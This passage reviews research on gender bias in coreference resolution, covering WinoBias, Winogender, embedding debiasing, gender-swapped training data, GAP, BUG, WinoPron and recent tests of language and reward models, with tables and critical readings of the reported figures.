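F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. In coreference, it measures how well the system's groups of phrases match the correct groups, so an F1 of 76 does not mean that exactly 76 percent of the sentences were right. These are the results on the development half:

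| System | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Difference | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 76.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 50.5 | 29.2 | 21.3 |
| Feature-based | 66.7 | 56.0 | 10.6 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 15.7 |
| Neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |

All six differences favour the pro-stereotypical sentences and are statistically significant. Their average is the figure that Zhao and colleagues put in their summary:

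$$\frac{39.2 + 21.3 + 10.6 + 15.7 + 26.6 + 13.5}{6} = \frac{126.9}{6} \approx 21.1.$$

This average weights each system and sentence type equally, although the differences range from 10.6 to 39.2 points. The same calculation gives 18.3 points on the half reserved for final testing. Most of the drop comes from the feature-based system, whose differences on that half were 4.6 points for Type 1 sentences and 10.7 for Type 2.

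The difference was smaller on Type 2 sentences, which have clear grammar, than on Type 1 for the neural and rule-based systems, but larger for the feature-based system. The rule-based system did worse on Type 2 than on Type 1 even when the pronoun fitted the stereotype.

### Sixty occupations, one at a time

When a system links "she" to the secretary instead of the physician, WinoBias does not show which occupation caused the error. The system may associate secretaries with women, physicians with men, or both. Winogender avoids this ambiguity by including only one occupation in each sentence. The other person is a participant such as "the passenger", or just "someone".

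Rudinger and colleagues wrote two sentences for each of 60 occupations. For paramedics, both begin "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". One ends "knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic, and the other ends "was already dead", so "she" is the passenger. Each sentence has versions with a specific participant, such as "the passenger", or "someone", and with a female, male or neutral pronoun ("they"). This gives 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences.

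They then checked that people agree on the answers, which Zhao and colleagues do not report doing for WinoBias. Ten online workers judged each sentence, and 94.9 percent of the 7,200 judgments matched the intended answer. The majority was right for 718 of the 720 sentences, and both exceptions used "they". This shows that readers can solve the sentences whatever the pronoun's gender. *WinoPron* (2024) later found other flaws in the dataset, such as treating different grammatical cases of a pronoun as equivalent.

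Rudinger and colleagues tested Stanford's rule-based system, the Berkeley system that Zhao and colleagues also tested (Rudinger's team calls it statistical), and a different neural system. The table's accuracy figures combine their results for male and female pronouns.

| | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male–female pairs resolved differently | 68% | 28% | 13% |
| Male pronouns linked to the occupation | 72% | 71% | 87% |
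| Female pronouns linked to the occupation | 29% | 63% | 80% |
| Neutral pronouns linked to the occupation | 1% | 50% | 36% |
| Accuracy, pro-stereotypical | 45.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy, anti-stereotypical | 23.8% | 42.9% | 41.7% |

The first row gives the most direct evidence that the systems use gender. The two sentences in each of the 240 pairs differ only in whether the pronoun is male or female, so the answer should never change. The rule-based system's answer changed in about 163 pairs.

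The neural system's answers depended less on gender, changing in 13 percent of pairs, but that does not mean it understood the sentences better. It usually linked the pronoun to the occupation, doing so for 87 percent of male pronouns and 80 percent of female ones, and its overall accuracy was about 46 percent. A system that always chose the occupation would never change its answer within a pair and would be right half the time.

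A good result on Winogender is weak evidence of fairness. Rudinger and colleagues, who created the test, say it can demonstrate gender bias but cannot prove its absence. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training. Six had no measurable gender lean on Winogender, but three of those six significantly preferred gender stereotypes on another test, StereoSet.

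### Managers in the workforce, in text and in predictions

To test whether the systems' pronoun links reflect the gender makeup of real occupations, Rudinger and colleagues scored each occupation by taking the percentage of female pronouns that a system linked to it and subtracting the percentage of male ones. They compared these scores with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on the share of women in each occupation. They also compared them with Bergsma and Lin's 2006 list, which estimates how often English nouns refer to men and women in 85 gigabytes of web news. Many coreference systems of the time used this list directly.

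| Correlation of a system's preferences with | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women in text | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Share of women in employment | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The rule-based system follows the text statistics especially closely. The two sets of statistics correlate (0.67), but the text shows fewer women in most occupations. For example, only 9.2 percent of mentions of "doctor" are female.

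Gender skew can grow from employment to text to system predictions, as it does for managers. In the employment data, 38.5 percent of managers are women, but in the text list, only 5.18 percent of the mentions of "manager" are female. None of the three systems linked a female pronoun to the manager in any test sentence.

The two steps probably have different causes. News does not cover managers in proportion to their numbers, and some mentions may refer to managers of men's sports teams. The step from 5.18 percent to zero can occur even if a system has learned the text statistics accurately. A coreference system has to choose one person, and if it always chooses the more likely one, a small minority never appears in its output. Similarly, a classifier with a perfectly calibrated 5 percent probability for "female" would never predict it without other evidence.

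The zero is based on only four sentences with "manager" and a female pronoun for each system. The correlations across all 60 occupations are better evidence that the systems follow the gender balance in text.

### Separating the embedding from the training data

The neural system in the WinoBias study could have learned its preferences from several sources. Its GloVe embeddings already placed "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman". In OntoNotes, its training text, more than 80 percent of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun are male, and references to men are more than twice as likely to include a job title. Zhao and colleagues retrained the system with changes to each source.

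They first replaced names with codes such as "E1", since names also signal gender. Then they replaced the GloVe vectors with ones debiased by hard debiasing, a method that Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Double-Hard Debias* that this method subtracts "she" from "he", "woman" from "man" and so on for ten pairs of words, and finds the main direction that the differences share. It then removes that direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "doctor", using the same kind of projection that INLP applies to biographies. Words such as "mother" keep their gender component.

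To balance the training text, Zhao and colleagues created a gender-swapped copy of OntoNotes. They asked online workers to rewrite phrases from part of the collection to refer to the other gender, extracted general rules such as "mother" → "father", and applied them to the whole text. They first replaced names with placeholders, because changing "his" to "her" in "John went to his house" would make it unclear whose house was meant. In "E1 went to her house", "her" can still refer to E1. Training on both copies means that every occupation appears equally often with male and female pronouns, while clues unrelated to gender stay the same.

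The table shows the neural system's F1 scores after each change.

| Training | OntoNotes | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Type 1 difference | Type 2 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names anonymised | 66.4 | 73.5 | 51.2 | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Names anonymised, debiased vectors | 66.5 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Names anonymised, swapped data | 66.2 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
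| Names anonymised, debiased vectors and swapped data | 66.3 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

(The published scores in the second row differ by 22.3 rather than 21.3, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

With all three changes, the remaining differences are no longer statistically significant and the system passes WinoBias. Its score on ordinary text fell by only 1.4 points, almost entirely because of anonymising the names. The average of its two Type 1 scores rose only from 62.7 to 63.4, because the anti-stereotypical score rose by 13.4 points while the pro-stereotypical score fell by 12.1. Many of the original system's correct answers apparently depended on the stereotype rather than the sentence's meaning.

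How much of the drop from 21.3 to 1.1 is attributed to the embedding and how much to the training data depends on the order of the changes. Debiased vectors remove 13.4 points if they come before the swapped data (from 21.3 to 7.9) but 4.8 if they come after it (from 5.9 to 1.1). The swapped data removes 15.4 points if it comes first (from 21.3 to 5.9) and 6.8 if it comes second (from 7.9 to 1.1). The two sources of bias overlap, perhaps because a system learns to use the gender in its vectors more when it is trained on unbalanced text than on balanced text.

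### Changing only the vectors

Other experiments left the training text unchanged and retrained the same neural system with different vectors. The table gives the Type 1 differences from two of them, one in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) and one by Wang and colleagues.

| Vectors | Zhao, Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 30.2 | 29.5 |
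| Hard-debiased GloVe | 15.7 | 19.7 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe without its gender number | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| Double-hard-debiased GloVe | – | 7.7 |

(The figure of 29.5 comes from the published scores, 77.7 and 48.2. The paper itself gives 29.0.)

Gender-neutral GloVe trains new vectors that hold gender information in one number and as little as possible in the others. A user can then drop that number. Double-hard debiasing tries to correct for word frequency, which distorts the gender direction. When Wang and colleagues doubled the sentences containing "boy" in the training text, the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed noticeably. Their method removes a direction associated with word frequency before removing gender.

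Only the vectors changed, so these results are good evidence that the embedding causes part of the difference. Replacing the vectors removed between a third and three quarters of that difference, and the scores on OntoNotes stayed within 0.6 points of the original. The exact size of each effect is uncertain, because the two studies disagree by more than eight points about gender-neutral GloVe and rank it and hard debiasing in opposite orders.

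*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) reduced the Type 1 difference to 0.4 points by changing only the vectors. Its method also pushes a word's vector away from neighbours that are close mainly because of gender, such as "nurse" and "housekeeper". The pro-stereotypical score fell from 76.2 to 61.4 and the anti-stereotypical score rose from 46.0 to 61.8, which again suggests that the original pro-stereotypical score had depended on gender cues. However, the scores for ordinary GloVe came from the earlier study by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, so some of the improvement could reflect a different training run.

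Vectors that produce only a small difference on WinoBias can still encode gender. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gonen and Goldberg, which showed that gender can be recovered from hard-debiased vectors because words with similar gender associations remain close together. As with the biographies, removing part of the information was enough to change the predictions. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) uses WinoBias to examine whether scores computed on the vectors can predict results such as these.

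### When training restores the association

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested the same neural system with a different measure. They wrote simple sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late", replaced "he" with "she", and compared the system's scores for linking each pronoun to the occupation. The average absolute difference across occupations was 3.00 for the original system, 2.03 with debiased vectors, 1.03 with gender-swapped training data and 0.51 with both. By this measure, the swapped data helped about twice as much as the debiased vectors. They called the data-swapping technique counterfactual data augmentation, which is now its usual name.

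They also tried a system that adjusts its word vectors while learning the coreference task. Debiasing the vectors before training reduced the difference only from 2.95 to 2.50, while swapped data reduced it to 0.93. Debiasing the vectors again after training had a further effect, so the system had evidently relearned some of the association from the text. But this also lowered the F1 score by two to three points, because the rest of the system had adapted to the old vectors.

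The two remedies do not always work well together. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) tested them on a variant of WinoBias without explicitly gendered words. Gender-swapped training data reduced the average difference from 17.4 to 6.4 points with ordinary GloVe, but increased it from 14.3 to 27.0 points with hard-debiased GloVe. A combination of remedies that passes WinoBias may therefore not work on other sentences.

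### The largest gap without any embeddings

Stanford's rule-based system has no word embeddings, yet it has the largest difference on both types of WinoBias sentence. In one of its first steps, it explicitly assigns a gender to each phrase, using the Bergsma and Lin list. If the list marks "surgeon" as male, the system can reject a link between "surgeon" and "she" before using the rest of the sentence. In an example from Rudinger and colleagues, the system links a male or neutral pronoun to the surgeon, but not the corresponding female pronoun.

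The feature-based system also uses the list, but combines it with other clues. Zhao and colleagues could not retrain the rule-based system, but they retrained the feature-based one with a balanced list, in which every noun had equal male and female counts. With names already anonymised, the balanced list cut the system's Type 1 difference from 9.1 to 0.2 points, while gender-swapped training data cut it only to 7.7. On Type 2 sentences, the balanced list cut the difference from 13.5 to 3.6 points, and the swapped data cut it to 9.6.

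Gender stereotypes can therefore enter a coreference system through a table of noun counts as well as through embeddings. A fixed rule can strengthen the table's effect, because it may prevent other evidence in the sentence from outweighing the counts. The table is easier to correct than an embedding, since Zhao and colleagues could balance it by editing the counts directly.

### Are occupational statistics legitimate evidence?

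One can object that any sensible reader would also use the gender makeup of occupations to interpret pronouns. If 95 percent of secretaries and 38 percent of physicians are women, then "she" is evidence that the pronoun refers to the secretary. Ignoring this evidence would cause more errors in sentences where the context doesn't settle who is meant.

Bayes' theorem shows how much weight the pronoun deserves. Let *c* be the rest of the sentence, and assume that within each occupation the context does not depend on gender. Then

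$$\frac{P(\text{physician} \mid \text{she}, c)}{P(\text{secretary} \mid \text{she}, c)} = \frac{P(\text{physician} \mid c)}{P(\text{secretary} \mid c)} \times \frac{P(\text{she} \mid \text{physician})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{secretary})}.$$

With the employment figures, the last fraction is 0.38/0.95, or 0.4. Suppose being overwhelmed with clients makes the physician ten times as likely as the secretary to be the person the pronoun refers to. If the pronoun is "she", the odds are still 4 to 1 in favour of the physician. A reader who gave the statistics their proper weight would answer correctly with either pronoun, so the statistics alone do not justify the mistake.

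The result changes if the reader takes the statistics from text. If women make up 9.2 percent of doctors instead of 38 percent, the odds for the physician fall to just under 1 to 1, and the secretary becomes the more likely answer. Part of the problem may therefore be that the systems learned a larger gender skew in occupations than exists in the workforce.

The main reply to the objection is that context settles the answer in these sentences. *The Knowref Coreference Corpus* (2018) makes this point about the physician sentence, where the systems miss the connection between being overwhelmed and hiring someone, which readers make easily. The 94.9 percent agreement on Winogender shows that, at least for its sentences, context usually outweighs any expectation about gender.

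The reply is less secure for WinoBias, which has no published human check of this kind. If the gender imbalance is strong enough, even accurate statistics could outweigh a moderately clear context. Men make up 62 percent of physicians but 5 percent of secretaries, so "he" favours the physician by about 12 to 1. If the context favoured the secretary by only 10 to 1, a reader using Bayes' theorem would choose the physician. But women make up 52 percent of editors and 48 percent of salespeople, so "she" is hardly any evidence for the editor, and the objection cannot justify a large preference there.

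A weaker reply is that the test is balanced. Each WinoBias sentence appears with both pronouns, so gender does not help predict the answers, but a system cannot learn this from ordinary text. A system also does not have to guess when a sentence is ambiguous. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) allowed language models to answer "unknown" for WinoBias sentences that it treated as ambiguous.

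Even when the statistics improve overall accuracy, the mistakes mainly affect female physicians and male secretaries, much as they affected female surgeons in "Bias in Bios".

People can make this mistake too. Rudinger and colleagues begin with the riddle of a boy who is injured in a car crash that kills his father. The surgeon refuses to operate, saying the boy is "my son". Most people reportedly fail to realise that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Rudinger and colleagues therefore treat human judgments as a minimum standard for a fair system rather than the final goal.

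### Little difference on ordinary text

Zhao and colleagues designed WinoBias to leave out most of the clues that a coreference system normally uses. To test the systems on more typical writing, they also swapped the genders in the OntoNotes development set and compared scores on the swapped and original text. They anonymised the names in both versions.

| System | Original OntoNotes | Gender-swapped OntoNotes |
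|---|---|---|
| Neural | 66.4 | 65.9 |
| Feature-based | 61.3 | 60.3 |

The neural system lost 0.5 points, which Zhao and colleagues did not consider a significant decline, and the feature-based system lost 1.0. Some of the loss may come from mistakes in the automatic swapping. The difference of 26.6 points on Type 1 sentences measures how the system behaves when gender conflicts with a clue that is hard for it to use. In ordinary documents, other clues, such as an earlier mention or the grammar of the sentence, usually identify the right person, so the difference does not estimate how much more often the system fails in everyday use.

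The small drop on OntoNotes could still hide frequent errors about the few female managers and physicians it mentions. The score covers every link between phrases, and most links do not involve an occupation and a gendered pronoun. If 2 percent of the links were as difficult as Type 1 sentences and the system's score fell by 26.6 points on those alone, its overall score would fall by only about 0.5 points. According to Zhao and colleagues, OntoNotes also contains too few women for a reliable separate test.

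## Coreference after 2018: contextual encoders, natural text and language models

The systems that failed WinoBias and Winogender in 2018 used fixed word vectors or none at all, and researchers wrote the test sentences by hand. Later work introduced contextual encoders and tests on natural text. The encoders made coreference systems more accurate, but with an early one, the gap on the hardest WinoBias sentences was as wide as before. The gaps on natural text are mostly smaller, and it is harder to tell whether gender causes them.

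### Gender in ELMo's vectors

ELMo, released in 2018, was one of the first widely used contextual encoders. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), much the same team that created WinoBias, looked for information about gender in its vectors. They began with ELMo's training text, which contains 5.3 million masculine pronouns and 1.6 million feminine ones. Even the occupations that WinoBias counts as female appear there more often with masculine pronouns (81,000 times) than with feminine ones (36,000).

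To locate gender in the vectors, they took 400 sentences with a gendered word, made a gender-swapped copy of each, and subtracted the occupation word's vector in one version from its vector in the other. They then looked for the directions along which these differences varied most. ELMo has two main gender directions, whereas GloVe has one. ELMo's first direction separates occupation words in sentences about men from those in sentences about women. The second separates words such as "lawyer" and "developer" from words such as "cashier" and "nurse". The vector for "nurse" in a sentence about a man can therefore combine a masculine signal from the context with a feminine one from the word itself.

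A probe given only the occupation word's vector correctly identified the gender in 95.1 percent of masculine cases and 80.6 percent of feminine ones. The team concluded that ELMo represents men's gender more accurately than women's. But a probe that predicts "male" in uncertain cases would produce the same pattern. The sample was also small. If the percentages come from the 62 held-out sentences and their swapped copies, the difference is nine sentences.

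### ELMo on WinoBias

The table shows F1 scores for the neural system from the original WinoBias study, which used GloVe, and for a successor that adds ELMo. Resolving the pronoun requires knowledge of the world in Type 1 sentences, while grammar is enough in Type 2.

| Vectors and remedy | OntoNotes | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Type 1 difference | Type 2 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
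| GloVe and ELMo | 72.7 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 | 7.1 |
| GloVe and ELMo, gender-swapped training data | 71.0 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| GloVe and ELMo, averaged vectors | 71.1 | 71.7 | 60.6 | 11.1 | 1.1 |

The newer system gained five points on ordinary text. On Type 1 sentences, nearly all of its improvement came in the pro-stereotypical versions. On Type 2, the anti-stereotypical score rose from 75.2 to 85.9, and the gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical scores halved. The newer system was apparently better at using grammar but no better at inferences such as why an overwhelmed person would hire help. The two systems differ in design, so not all of the change is due to ELMo.

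Retraining the system on original and gender-swapped text almost eliminated the difference, as it had with GloVe. ELMo itself stayed the same, so the system's input still encoded gender even though its errors were now nearly equal. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* also found that reducing the difference on WinoBias did not require debiasing the contextual vectors.

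The other remedy, which requires no retraining, runs the encoder on each test sentence and on a gender-swapped copy, then averages the two sets of vectors. This removed most of the Type 2 difference but left a difference of 11.1 points on Type 1 in the better of two versions. Averaging should cancel the gender information that a word's vector gets from its context, but it cannot cancel the association of "nurse" with women, which is the same in both copies. This may be why part of the difference remained.

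### Ambiguous pronouns in Wikipedia

In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) collected 4,454 passages from Wikipedia, each with a pronoun and two names it might refer to, for a total of 8,908 pronoun–name pairs. Their search found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so they sampled more of the feminine passages to make the numbers equal. Three people judged each passage, and all three agreed on 73 percent of them.

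Both names in a GAP passage belong to people of the same gender, so the pronoun's gender cannot help a system choose between them. GAP therefore tests whether a system handles passages about women and passages about men equally well, but it does not test occupational stereotypes.

All four coreference systems that Webster and colleagues tested had lower F1 scores for feminine pronouns than for masculine ones. The table shows the weakest of the four, Stanford's rule-based system, and the strongest, the neural system from the WinoBias study, along with three simple rules that ignore gender. The last two columns show how these rules perform when they choose only between the two marked names, rather than among all the names in the passage.

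| Method | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine, two names | Feminine, two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 55.4 | 45.5 | – | – |
| Neural system | 67.2 | 62.2 | – | – |
| Random name | 43.6 | 39.3 | 47.5 | 50.5 |
| Nearest name | 50.1 | 42.4 | 50.6 | 47.5 |
| Name with the same grammatical role | 67.1 | 63.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 |

The neural system has a gap of 5.0 points, but the grammatical rule, which cannot be biased, has a gap of 4.0. The rule's gap disappears when there are only two names to choose from. Much of the gap therefore seems to arise because the passages about women mention more people.

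Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, measured this imbalance by marking every name in the test passages. Feminine passages contain 6.30 names on average and masculine ones 5.55. The correct name is also further from the pronoun in feminine passages. They then weighted the passages so that the masculine and feminine halves matched on both properties. This made random guessing equally accurate on both halves, whereas before it had been 85 percent as accurate on feminine passages as on masculine ones. But when they rescored 16 published coreference models with these weights, most of the models' gender gaps changed only slightly.

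The passages may also differ in ways that weighting on two properties does not capture. *Counter-GAP* (2023) avoids this problem by using minimal pairs made from passages of fiction. The encoder SpanBERT had a much smaller gender gap on these pairs than on GAP or the unpaired fiction passages, and the gaps on those two sets were in opposite directions. A gap measured on natural text can therefore reflect the text more than the model.

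That explanation works less well for OntoNotes, where Webster and colleagues scored the same systems on links between pronouns and names. The neural system scored 68.9 for masculine pronouns and 51.9 for feminine ones, but the rule-based system scored 47.7 and 53.2. If the passages about women were harder, both systems should have done worse on them. The neural system may have a 17-point gap because it learned from OntoNotes, where most of the people are men. But the feminine pronouns in this test belong to only 104 groups of linked phrases, so a few long documents could have a large effect on the scores.

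### Occupations in 108,419 natural sentences

GAP links pronouns to names, so it does not test whether the occupational stereotypes found with WinoBias also affect coreference in natural text. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, searched Wikipedia and medical research papers for sentences that match 14 grammatical patterns linking an occupation to a pronoun. Their dataset, BUG, has 108,419 sentences, about 28 times as many as WinoBias and Winogender combined. Of BUG's sentences, 54,009 are stereotypical and 29,877 anti-stereotypical according to US employment figures, and the rest are neutral.

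The patterns sometimes match a pronoun to the wrong person. In a sentence about a physician who respects "her autonomy", the pronoun refers to the patient, but the pattern labels the physician as female. Seventeen people checked a sample of about 1,700 sentences and judged 85 percent of the labels correct. Levy and colleagues tested SpanBERT on this sample.

| Model | Accuracy | Masculine minus feminine | Stereotypical minus anti-stereotypical |
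|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 65.1 | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| SpanBERT, further trained on anti-stereotypical sentences | 64.1 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

So a stereotype gap also appears in natural sentences. Levy and colleagues compare SpanBERT's 6.0-point gap on these sentences with the older neural system's 13.5-point gap on WinoBias Type 2, and suggest that SpanBERT's larger size may explain the smaller gap. But the model and the test sentences both changed, so either or both could explain the difference.

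The two gaps in the table may also overlap. The checked sample has 1,337 masculine pronouns and 383 feminine ones. If feminine pronouns are more common among its anti-stereotypical sentences, a system that handles all feminine pronouns badly will seem to follow stereotypes. Levy and colleagues published a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences, but these SpanBERT figures do not come from it.

Training on anti-stereotypical sentences halved the stereotype gap and lowered accuracy by one point. The gap also shrank as the distance between the occupation and the pronoun grew, but only because SpanBERT's accuracy fell towards chance on both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

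### Faults in the templates

Hand-written sentence pairs offer control that natural sentences lack, but they have faults too. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) inspected samples of WinoBias and all 120 Winogender templates. They found no problem in 22 percent of the sampled WinoBias Type 1 pairs, 38 percent of the sampled Type 2 pairs and 58 percent of the Winogender templates.

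The problems vary in seriousness. Some sentences have grammatical errors or missing words. In one WinoBias sentence, a supervisor berates an accountant "for his poor behavior", and the official answer is that "his" refers to the supervisor. In another, a laborer persuades a clerk to give up "because he was stronger", which adds a stereotype about strength to the one about occupations. Winogender sometimes pairs an occupation with a supposedly neutral word, such as "homeowner", that may also have a gender association.

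Blodgett and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks may not measure stereotyping effectively. The minimal pairs in the two coreference tests limit this problem, though. A system that ignores the pronoun's gender will choose the same person in both versions of a sentence, so a typo or a wrong official answer lowers both scores equally. A large difference between the two scores is therefore still good evidence that a system uses gender, but the faults make it harder to say which stereotype is responsible and how large its effect is.

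### Separating "she" from "her"

*WinoPron* (2024) corrects an imbalance in the grammatical forms of Winogender's pronouns. Of the 120 Winogender templates, 89 use subject pronouns such as "she", 27 use possessives and only four use object pronouns such as "him". WinoPron has 120 templates of each kind. It also corrects pairs whose two sentences differed before the pronoun, and adds the newer pronoun "xe" ("xem", "xyr"), which some people use instead of "he" or "she". This gives 360 templates with four pronouns each, or 1,440 sentences.

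All nine models in the study scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by about 10 points on average. The table gives F1 scores for three of them. LingMess is a specialised coreference system, and FLAN-T5-xxl is a language model that answers questions about each sentence.

| | LingMess | SpanBERT-large | FLAN-T5-xxl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 85.5 | 82.0 | 97.5 |
| WinoPron | 64.4 | 70.1 | 88.8 |
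| Subject pronouns | 73.5 | 77.2 | 96.7 |
| Object pronouns | 52.2 | 59.5 | 79.1 |
| Possessive pronouns | 67.4 | 73.6 | 90.7 |
| he, him, his | 79.2 | 71.5 | 90.2 |
| she, her | 76.3 | 71.6 | 89.9 |
| they, them, their | 67.5 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| xe, xem, xyr | 8.5 | 68.5 | 87.3 |

Object pronouns were the hardest for every model, possibly because "him" occurs about half as often as "he" or "his" in large collections of training text. The overall difference between "he" and "she" was smaller, at most three points in this table. But opposite errors could cancel out in these averages, for example if a model links "she" too rarely to plumbers and too often to hairdressers.

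WinoPron detects such errors by finding pairs of sentences that a model solves with one pronoun but not with another. SpanBERT-large linked all three forms of "he" to the secretary too rarely. Most biases, however, did not carry over from one form to another. For SpanBERT-large, no occupation had a biased result for both "she" and the object form "her". WinoPron has only one pair of sentences for each occupation and form, so the wording of individual sentences may explain part of this. The lack of overlap is still a reason not to infer from one sentence that a model links an occupation to a gender.

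SpanBERT-large's errors also follow a pattern. It resolved 69.7 percent of the sentences correctly, which means about 30 errors in every 50 pairs of sentences. If each error fell in a different pair, 20 of the 50 pairs, or 40 percent, would be entirely correct. The actual figure was 41.2 percent, so few pairs contained two errors. When the model failed, it had nearly always chosen the same person in both sentences, regardless of the ending.

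### Singular "they" and newer pronouns

LingMess's score of 8.5 for "xe" probably has little to do with stereotypes. On sentences that mention only one person, it linked "xe" to that person 1.1 percent of the time, so it seems not to treat the word as a pronoun. The low "xe" score also accounts for about half of LingMess's 21-point drop from Winogender to WinoPron, since its average for the other three pronouns is about 74.

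LingMess had more trouble with singular "they" than with "he" or "she". It found the right person 58.9 percent of the time for "they", compared with 78.6 percent for "he". "They" can also refer to several people, and the researchers had to discard draft sentences in which it was ambiguous. FLAN-T5-xxl handled all four pronouns about equally well overall, but it succeeded consistently with every pronoun on only 43.9 percent of the templates. The less accurate SpanBERT-large did so on 60.0 percent.

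### Filling in a pronoun or resolving it

Many studies of language models use the same sentences for a different task. Lin and colleagues, for example, replace the pronoun in WinoBias sentences with a gap and compare the probabilities of the words that could fill it. In the original task, a system is given the pronoun and has to identify whom it refers to, so there is a correct answer. When the task is to fill the gap in "The physician hired the secretary because ___ was overwhelmed with clients", both "he" and "she" are acceptable.

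A model can assign a higher probability to the stereotypical pronoun in the gap and still resolve either pronoun correctly. In the previous section's example, a reader who relied on employment figures still chose the physician when the pronoun was "she". If the same reader had to fill a gap known to refer to the physician, "he" would be the better guess by 62 to 38. Resolving the pronoun tests whether the association revealed by filling the gap overrides the rest of the sentence.

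Many language models process text from left to right, so the probability they assign to a pronoun depends only on the words before it. In a Type 1 sentence, the words that show who the pronoun refers to usually come after it.

*The Confidence Trap*, published in January 2026, uses the gap version. It tested six open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters on WinoBias Type 2 sentences, after replacing the other occupation with "person". An answer counted as correct if it matched the pronoun that human annotators considered stereotypical. Five models matched the annotators in 63 to 69 percent of sentences, and Gemma-2-9B matched them in 51 percent.

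The study also measured calibration, or how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. The average mismatch was 43 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and 15 to 24 for the other models. Gemma-2-9B's mismatch was 7 points where the annotators expected a masculine pronoun and 90 where they expected a feminine one. A model that almost always predicts "he" with high confidence would produce these figures, so Gemma-2-9B's 51 percent is not a sign of fairness.

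An answer counts as "correct" here when it matches the stereotype, so higher accuracy does not mean the model is fairer. Adjusting the probabilities to improve calibration raised GPT-J-6B's accuracy from 69.2 to 76.9 percent, which means its answers matched the stereotypes more often.

### Keeping track of pronouns in German

A missing pronoun can have a correct answer if the text has already shown which pronoun the person uses. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven language models on such cases in German. One sentence introduces a vet and her pronoun, up to five more describe someone who uses a different pronoun, and the last leaves a gap where the vet's pronoun belongs.

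The models were nearly perfect with "er" (he) and "sie" (she) when no one else was mentioned in between, partly because German nouns usually show gender, as in "Tierärztin" (female vet). Adding a single sentence about someone else made all the models much less accurate, and in 57 to 86 percent of their errors, they repeated that person's pronoun. Across all conditions, accuracy averaged 66.5 percent for "er" and 63.2 percent for "sie", a difference that was not statistically significant. Any occupational stereotypes were weak and varied with grammatical form.

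Accuracy for two newer pronouns, "xier" and "en", was almost zero without an introductory sentence. With one, it averaged 66.7 percent for "xier" and 23.5 percent for "en".

Mewes and colleagues did not test chat models or models trained to reason step by step, but they cite another 2026 study by Gautam in which reasoning models barely beat chance on the English version with intervening people. These errors come from mixing up the people in the text, so a model can use the wrong pronoun for someone without relying on a stereotype.

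### Recent models and familiar sentences

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (September 2026) asked ten models, including more advanced systems, to assign a gender to phrases that carry a masculine or feminine stereotype. GPT-5.5 went against the stereotype about 10 percent of the time for both kinds of phrase, and Claude Fable 5 about 12 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 31 percent of the feminine phrases but only 1 percent of the masculine ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 7 percent of the feminine phrases and 28 percent of the masculine ones.

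Reward models also differ in the direction of their bias. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, six leaned towards masculine pronouns on Winogender and four towards feminine ones. Neither study shows whether a current model would misread a sentence whose context makes the answer clear. The phrases in the September study involve no coreference, so its task is closer to filling in a blank than to resolving a pronoun.

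WinoBias and Winogender have been public since 2018, so their sentences may be in newer models' training data. A model that has memorised the answers can resolve those sentences correctly without being any less biased. Suppose its accuracy on unfamiliar sentences is 90 percent for pro-stereotypical cases and 70 percent for anti-stereotypical ones. If it has memorised the answers to 40 percent of each kind, the measured gap falls from 20 points to 12. Memorisation could also affect the gap-filling version, because the datasets contain each sentence with both pronouns, and learning both would make their probabilities more equal.

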